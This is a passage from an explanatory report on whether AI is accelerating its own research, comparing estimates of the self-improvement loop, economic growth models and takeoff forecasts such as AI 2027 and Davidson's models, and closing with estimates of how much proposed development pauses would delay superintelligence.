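| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% | 0.47 |
| Uplift is twofold | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Uplift is 1.4-fold | 15% | 2% | 0.14 |
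| Fourfold uplift applies only to labour, which provides a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |

Only the tenfold estimate raises the loop's strength above 1. It comes from Epoch AI's Anson Ho and covers improvements throughout a model's development, while the original threefold estimate covers only pretraining. The lower uplift figures come from a METR survey of technical workers, who reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If efficiency grew tenfold a year but the uplift was only twofold, the loop's strength would be 0.59, almost the same as in the original calculation.

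The last row accounts for research needing chips as well as labour, which Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge but leave out of the 9% figure. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour provides a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift multiplies the total by only about 1.6.

Another part of their paper suggests a further check on the result. Older estimates of the trade-off between better models and more computation imply that one extra point on the index is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. How much those copies help depends on AI labour's role in research, which economists usually measure by its share of spending. If a point is equivalent to 30% more copies, AI labour would have to make up about half of research spending for each point to add 15% to research effort. If it is equivalent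 to only 15% more, even a 100% share would not quite be enough. The check is rough because companies don't publish this share and the trade-off estimates are from 2023. It suggests that the loop could cross the threshold only after companies had moved a large part of their research budgets from people and experiments to running AI.

The return to research may also have changed. The value of 1 assumes that research effort was tripling each year, but companies have since greatly increased the computation they use for AI research agents. If effort is now growing faster but efficiency is not, the return is below 1 and the threshold is higher. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions whether an explosion can be inferred from past growth rates at all, because additional researchers cannot always work usefully in parallel.

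#### Why the average may be out of date

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect probably changed over that time. If uplift rose only to 1.5 over the first 11 points and then from 1.5 to 4 over the last five, the average would still be 9% per point, but the recent effect would be about 20%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

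A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. In their model, if the other inputs kept growing, a loop with a constant strength of 0.56 would eventually make progress at least about 2.3 times as fast as without AI's help (1/(1 − 0.56)). METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that cannot yet sustain an acceleration.

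### Naam's estimate

Naam thinks the self-improvement loop is much weaker than 0.56. He estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas a loop with a strength of 0.56 would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

Much of the gap could come from different assumptions about how much AI currently helps with research. If labour provides a third of research effort, the formula used by Cunningham and colleagues implies that the loop must become about 5 times stronger with a fourfold uplift, and about 11 times stronger with a twofold one. These figures almost exactly match Naam's range. The two estimates can therefore share the same basic mathematics and rate of algorithmic improvement and still differ by a factor of three to six.

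Naam thinks the evidence favours the lower figures. He stresses that even on the shortest research tasks, which take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents completed only 86% without help. He also points to a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously eventually, but he doubts this will become a runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he expects improvements to keep getting harder to find.

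Naam's range seems more realistic than a factor of 1.8 for the average effect up to mid-2026, because the fourfold uplift almost certainly overstates the effect on research as a whole. His range is less informative about the newest models. If the self-improvement loop is strengthening quickly, a fivefold gap might soon close, and neither estimate includes a measurement of how fast the gap is shrinking.

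### Whether output would follow

Faster AI progress, even if it happened, might not speed up economic growth much. Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with an economy that needs both cognitive and physical work, where AI improves itself until it is unboundedly good at cognitive tasks. If physical work does not get more productive, output rises only modestly, because more thinking can't replace it. Output also explodes if the AI keeps finding better ways to do physical work, but the laws of nature may limit these improvements, as thermodynamics limits the efficiency of power plants.

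One input can improve enormously without transforming economic growth. The fastest computer of 2016 did about 10¹¹ times as many calculations per second as a leading machine of 1943, yet growth did not accelerate over that period. Economists call the general problem Baumol's cost disease. As some things become cheap, spending shifts towards the things that are still hard to produce, and overall growth increasingly depends on progress in those.

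#### The case for explosive output

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, find a much larger effect on output. They calculate what share of tasks AI would have to take over for growth to become explosive, using past returns to research and the share of income that goes to workers. If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% is enough. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate, so the effect rises steeply just before the threshold. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods, because returns in chip research have diminished much more slowly than elsewhere.

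In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. In practice, this would mean a period of extremely fast growth. An economy only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to reach that point.

Both the 13% and the six years depend on an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between tasks. Suppose AI takes over 13% of tasks and AI labour then grows a thousandfold. With an elasticity of 1, output rises about 2.5-fold and would keep rising if more AI labour were added. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by 15% and can never rise further, because the other 87% of tasks limit it.

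#### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti emphasise this problem in their 2026 paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*. A weak link is a task that the economy cannot do without and that improves slowly. According to Davidson and colleagues, Jones and Tonetti's argument leads to "endogenous dampening", in which each addition of AI labour contributes less than the last, so growth caused by AI trails off. Jones had reached a similar conclusion with Aghion in 2017, when he also showed that growth could explode if machines took over every task.

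Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but reply that AI may take over new tasks fast enough to make up for the dampening. They show that growth can then still be explosive. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks. It is hard to settle from past data, because earlier machines never came close to taking over all the tasks in a sector, let alone in the economy.

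Trammell and Korinek review the wider research in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, first issued in 2023 and revised in 2026. They find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate under a wide range of assumptions, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research and development would speed up this increase but might not cause it alone. AI companies are automating research first, and automating much of production still requires capable robots. If these findings hold, several years of rapid AI progress could pass before output grew much faster.

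Current output data can't show which side is right. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These effects are tiny compared with an explosion, but one would also expect small effects early on if AI had so far taken over few tasks outside software. Output statistics also miss some benefits. Cunningham and colleagues cite another study estimating that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than the companies earn from them.

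In July 2026, more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, signed a statement urging economists and policymakers to "act now to understand the economics of transformative AI". Davidson and colleagues were among the first to sign. One of them, Anton Korinek, now leads research on the economics of transformative AI at the Anthropic Institute, but did his work on explosive growth at the University of Virginia. The statement shows that many economists take the possibility seriously, but people can support its call for more research whether they expect growth of 3% or 30% a year.

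## How forecasters have assessed the speed claims

Forecasters turn guesses about returns, chips and research labour into dates and probabilities. Most of those who predicted how much AI would speed up research in 2026 guessed too low, if METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled. Several have since moved their dates earlier by years.

### How a takeoff forecast is built

A typical forecaster picks a starting capability, estimates how much AI speeds up research at each later stage, and adds delays such as training runs.

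Suppose a company starts with an AI that can do all of its coding. Without AI, people would need five years to get from there to an AI that can do all the research, and another 20 years to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. If AI makes research five times faster in the first stage and 40 times faster in the second, the stages take 12 months and 6 months. Two three-month training runs bring the total to two years.

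The early speed-up matters most here. Raising the later speed-up from 40 to 80 saves only three months, while lowering the early one from five to two adds 18 months.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The report weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means the necessary changes would be profitable and take organisations less than a year.

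Davidson ranks AI systems by *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. He thought an AI that could do all tasks might need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as one that could do 20% of them, most likely around 10,000 times. More investment, better chips and better algorithms close the gap, and AI increasingly helps with the research. He set ρ at −0.5, which makes bottlenecks more severe than they would be at the values he later considered plausible for AI research, −0.2 to 0.

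One of Davidson's calculations shows why software could improve so quickly once AI can do all the work. If 20,000 researchers double its efficiency every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumed that a doubling would take 100 times as much work by that point, or 4 million researcher-years. But the chips that had trained such an AI could run 100 million copies of it on a tenth of their capacity. Dividing 4 million researcher-years among 100 million copies gives about two weeks for the next doubling, though Davidson put it at about a month.

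In his central scenario, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about three years, and superintelligence follows within 1 to 12 months. He expected full automation around 2043, partly because he thought the surge in AI investment would start around 2034. That surge was well under way by 2025, so this part of the forecast was much too late.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Davidson also used Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano had predicted a slow takeoff. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

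Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that each doubling of output would take about half as long as the one before. Davidson expected a few doublings to take only a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and thought there was a more than 20% chance of a doubling over eight times faster than the previous one. No doubling since 1913 has been even twice as fast as the previous one, although four between 1100 and 1913 were two to three times as fast.

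Economic data can refute Christiano's prediction but have not tested it yet. If output doubled within one year before 2030, he would almost certainly be wrong, because there would hardly be time for a four-year doubling first. If output never doubles that fast, the prediction will never be tested. Output could also lag years behind AI progress. Christiano now expects very rapid AI progress soon, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 post by thezvi.

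### Davidson and Houlden's software-only model

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. It holds experiment compute fixed and makes the disputed assumption that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, which means extra labour always helps. The simulations draw the other main quantities from wide ranges.

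| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 |
| Return to research, reduced for fixed compute | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 |
| Room for further efficiency gains | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times |

Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years' worth. For the same progress within four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. Davidson and Houlden do not trust the exact numbers, but they think a thirtyfold acceleration would require a major new paradigm.

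In this model, three years of progress in one year is fairly likely even without a runaway loop. Software is assumed to have accounted for half of recent progress, so a steady eightfold speed-up in software would produce four years' worth in one. Ten years' worth usually requires further acceleration, which is harder to sustain because the return to research falls in equal steps, reaching zero at the ceiling. If the return starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling.

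The estimate of the initial speed-up draws partly on a survey of five researchers. On average, they said such AI would speed up overall progress by a factor of 5 when asked directly, but by a factor of 14 when they estimated the separate sources of the speed-up. Because the survey's result nearly tripled depending on how the question was asked, it is a weak basis for precise probabilities.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

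The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027. AI passes human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to the summary in *Introducing AI 2027*.

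As in the made-up example above, the forecasters calculated the takeoff by estimating how long people would need for each stage without AI, then dividing by a speed-up. Davidson and Houlden cite speed-ups of 5 times for an AI that matches the best human coders and 417 times for a superhuman researcher. AI researchers whom the forecasters interviewed thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow their work by only 40%, so scarce chips did little to slow the forecast takeoff. Davidson and Houlden's model gives only about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the forecasters predicted.

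Kokotajlo and colleagues later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their median dates were somewhat later. In a separate supplement, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the takeoff would start. They saw a substantial chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, though a month later Lifland moved his forecast to a later date.

The dates have since moved in both directions.

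| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding about 3–5 years later than in the previous model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers likely in 2027 |

一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034?") gives the December model's typical dates as May 2031 for the automation of coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. The article attributes the delay to shortages of power, data centres and chips. The forecasters' own account, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), attributes much of the delay to expecting smaller speed-ups before coding was fully automated, the early stage to which such forecasts are most sensitive.

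In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecast dates earlier because coding agents had improved faster than they expected (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, they had added a method based on uplift, which extrapolates the extra work that AI makes possible (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). For example, an engineer who gets twice as much done with AI has an uplift of 2. If the extra part doubles every six months, uplift rises to 3, then 5, then 9.

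#### The November revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the largest change in forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, about five months ahead of the original scenario. All of them now expect AI to be able to replace every human AI researcher in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been around 2030. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

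Several simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One extends the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line, and another extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated. Most of the extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation.

The group's full model gave an even earlier median, February 2027, when the forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. This result deserves less weight than the extrapolations, because even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. The remaining simulations are therefore its most extreme, and they may share whatever made the model wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required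 AI's speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates moved later.

None of the three takeoff models includes a separate limit on data. Davidson and Houlden count better data as better software, and the other two models rely mainly on effective compute. If useful data became harder to produce above human level, all three could predict a takeoff that is too fast.

### Forecasts from outside the models

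In METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Because the study was a pilot, these figures are only a rough guide to what either group believes.

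These figures are far lower than Davidson and Houlden's 60%, but that estimate applies only once AI can do all the research. If a threefold acceleration required such AI and had a 60% chance of happening once it existed, the experts' answer would imply a one-in-three chance of such AI arriving in time, and the superforecasters' answer about one in eight. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about when AI will be able to do all the research, rather than how fast progress would be afterwards.

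Other forecasts address when AI development will be automated. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa used a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures model and projected 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Neither forecast estimates how long a takeoff would last, and Kwa's predates the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic.

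### Who was too low and who was too high

Few speed forecasts can be scored yet, and the score often depends on which company or measure one uses.

| Forecast | Evidence by late 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's quantitative predictions | Progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75% | Too high |
| AI 2027's speed-up from AI | About five months ahead at Anthropic | Too low |
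| Ryan Greenblatt: 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | About 1.7 times at Anthropic | Too low |
| AI Futures model, August 2026: under 4% for at least 1.7 times in November | About 1.7 times at Anthropic | Too low |
| Pilot study: threefold by 2029 | About twofold at Anthropic from all causes | Open |

The first row comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events. Overall progress was at 65% of the scenario's pace, and the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 if that pace continued. The individual measures varied widely. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the predicted level and later overtook it, but uplift from AI was at only 17%. Uplift matters most for a takeoff. It went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it within nine months, so either it grew very quickly or the estimates are unreliable.

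In August 2025, Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there was no particular reason to expect qualitatively faster progress over the next two years. METR's researchers had not expected a marked acceleration either. If METR's central estimate for Anthropic is right, both forecasts were too cautious.

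The verdict on Greenblatt's forecast is uncertain, however. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.24 times, which is within the range he forecast. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up up to October. A forecast for the typical leading company may have been about right even if Anthropic went much faster.

Naam thinks the fast forecasts are still too high. He calculated time horizons for real work at OpenAI, which lagged behind benchmark extrapolations and grew much more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario implied. This is consistent with faster progress on benchmarks, but it is evidence against forecasts that treat benchmark gains as equal gains in research ability.

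Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a date that is close but has not yet arrived. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged the prediction unlikely to come true. That doubt looks justified so far, since people still choose nearly all the research questions at the leading companies.

### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

The day after METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of progress was a bigger change than it sounded. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

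Her argument works backwards from the doubling:

1. Chips supply part of AI progress, and AI had not sped that part up. Software progress must therefore have sped up by more than twofold, perhaps two- to threefold after allowing for uncertainty about AI's share.
2. Software research needs both labour and experiment compute. If they matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold.
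3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary increase in labour is perhaps tenfold.

Cotra compares this tenfold speedup to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. A team ten times as large would achieve less than researchers sped up in this way. The tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff reported, although such self-reports are weak evidence.

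If these gains compound through the self-improvement loop, a "naive" extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

A simplified calculation shows how much the result depends on how strongly progress compounds. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and the pace doubles again after each year's worth of progress at the old rate. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after that three, then one and a half, and so on. The whole series adds up to 12 months. If the pace doubles only after every two years' worth, the series takes 24 months. If the pace stays constant, there is no explosion, and the next 12 months bring two years' worth of progress.

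The past year fits the 24-month version better, because Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress while its pace roughly doubled. But AI's contribution seems to have grown mainly in 2026, so the yearly figure may understate how quickly the loop strengthened.

Cotra's own assumptions also make the second doubling of the pace harder than the first. If software used to supply half of all progress, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve three times as fast, which takes nine times the labour. Doubling the pace again requires software to improve seven times as fast as it originally did, which takes 49 times the original labour, even before easy ideas run out. AI would therefore have to raise researchers' output more than fivefold beyond the level needed for the first doubling. That is possible if research labour becomes almost free, but one doubling is little evidence that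 the next will come as quickly.

She calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and says it could be much higher or lower. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that she also agrees the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". According to Mother Jones, even people who fear extreme risks from AI mostly expect them to be a few years away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI replaces all human AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to that happened by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

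### What a six-week delay would change

Forecasters can also use takeoff models to estimate which delays matter. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects.

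| Restriction | Median delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

In the model, putting off a training run loses little time because other research continues, and the run can use whatever the company discovers before it starts. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

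A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new AI model, so the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research would slow only moderately because the company could keep using its previous, slightly worse AI model.

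Both estimates come from a model that did not predict the acceleration at Anthropic. They would be too low if progress depended more on large training runs than the model assumes. That might be the case if the benefits of many of the best algorithms appear only at full scale.
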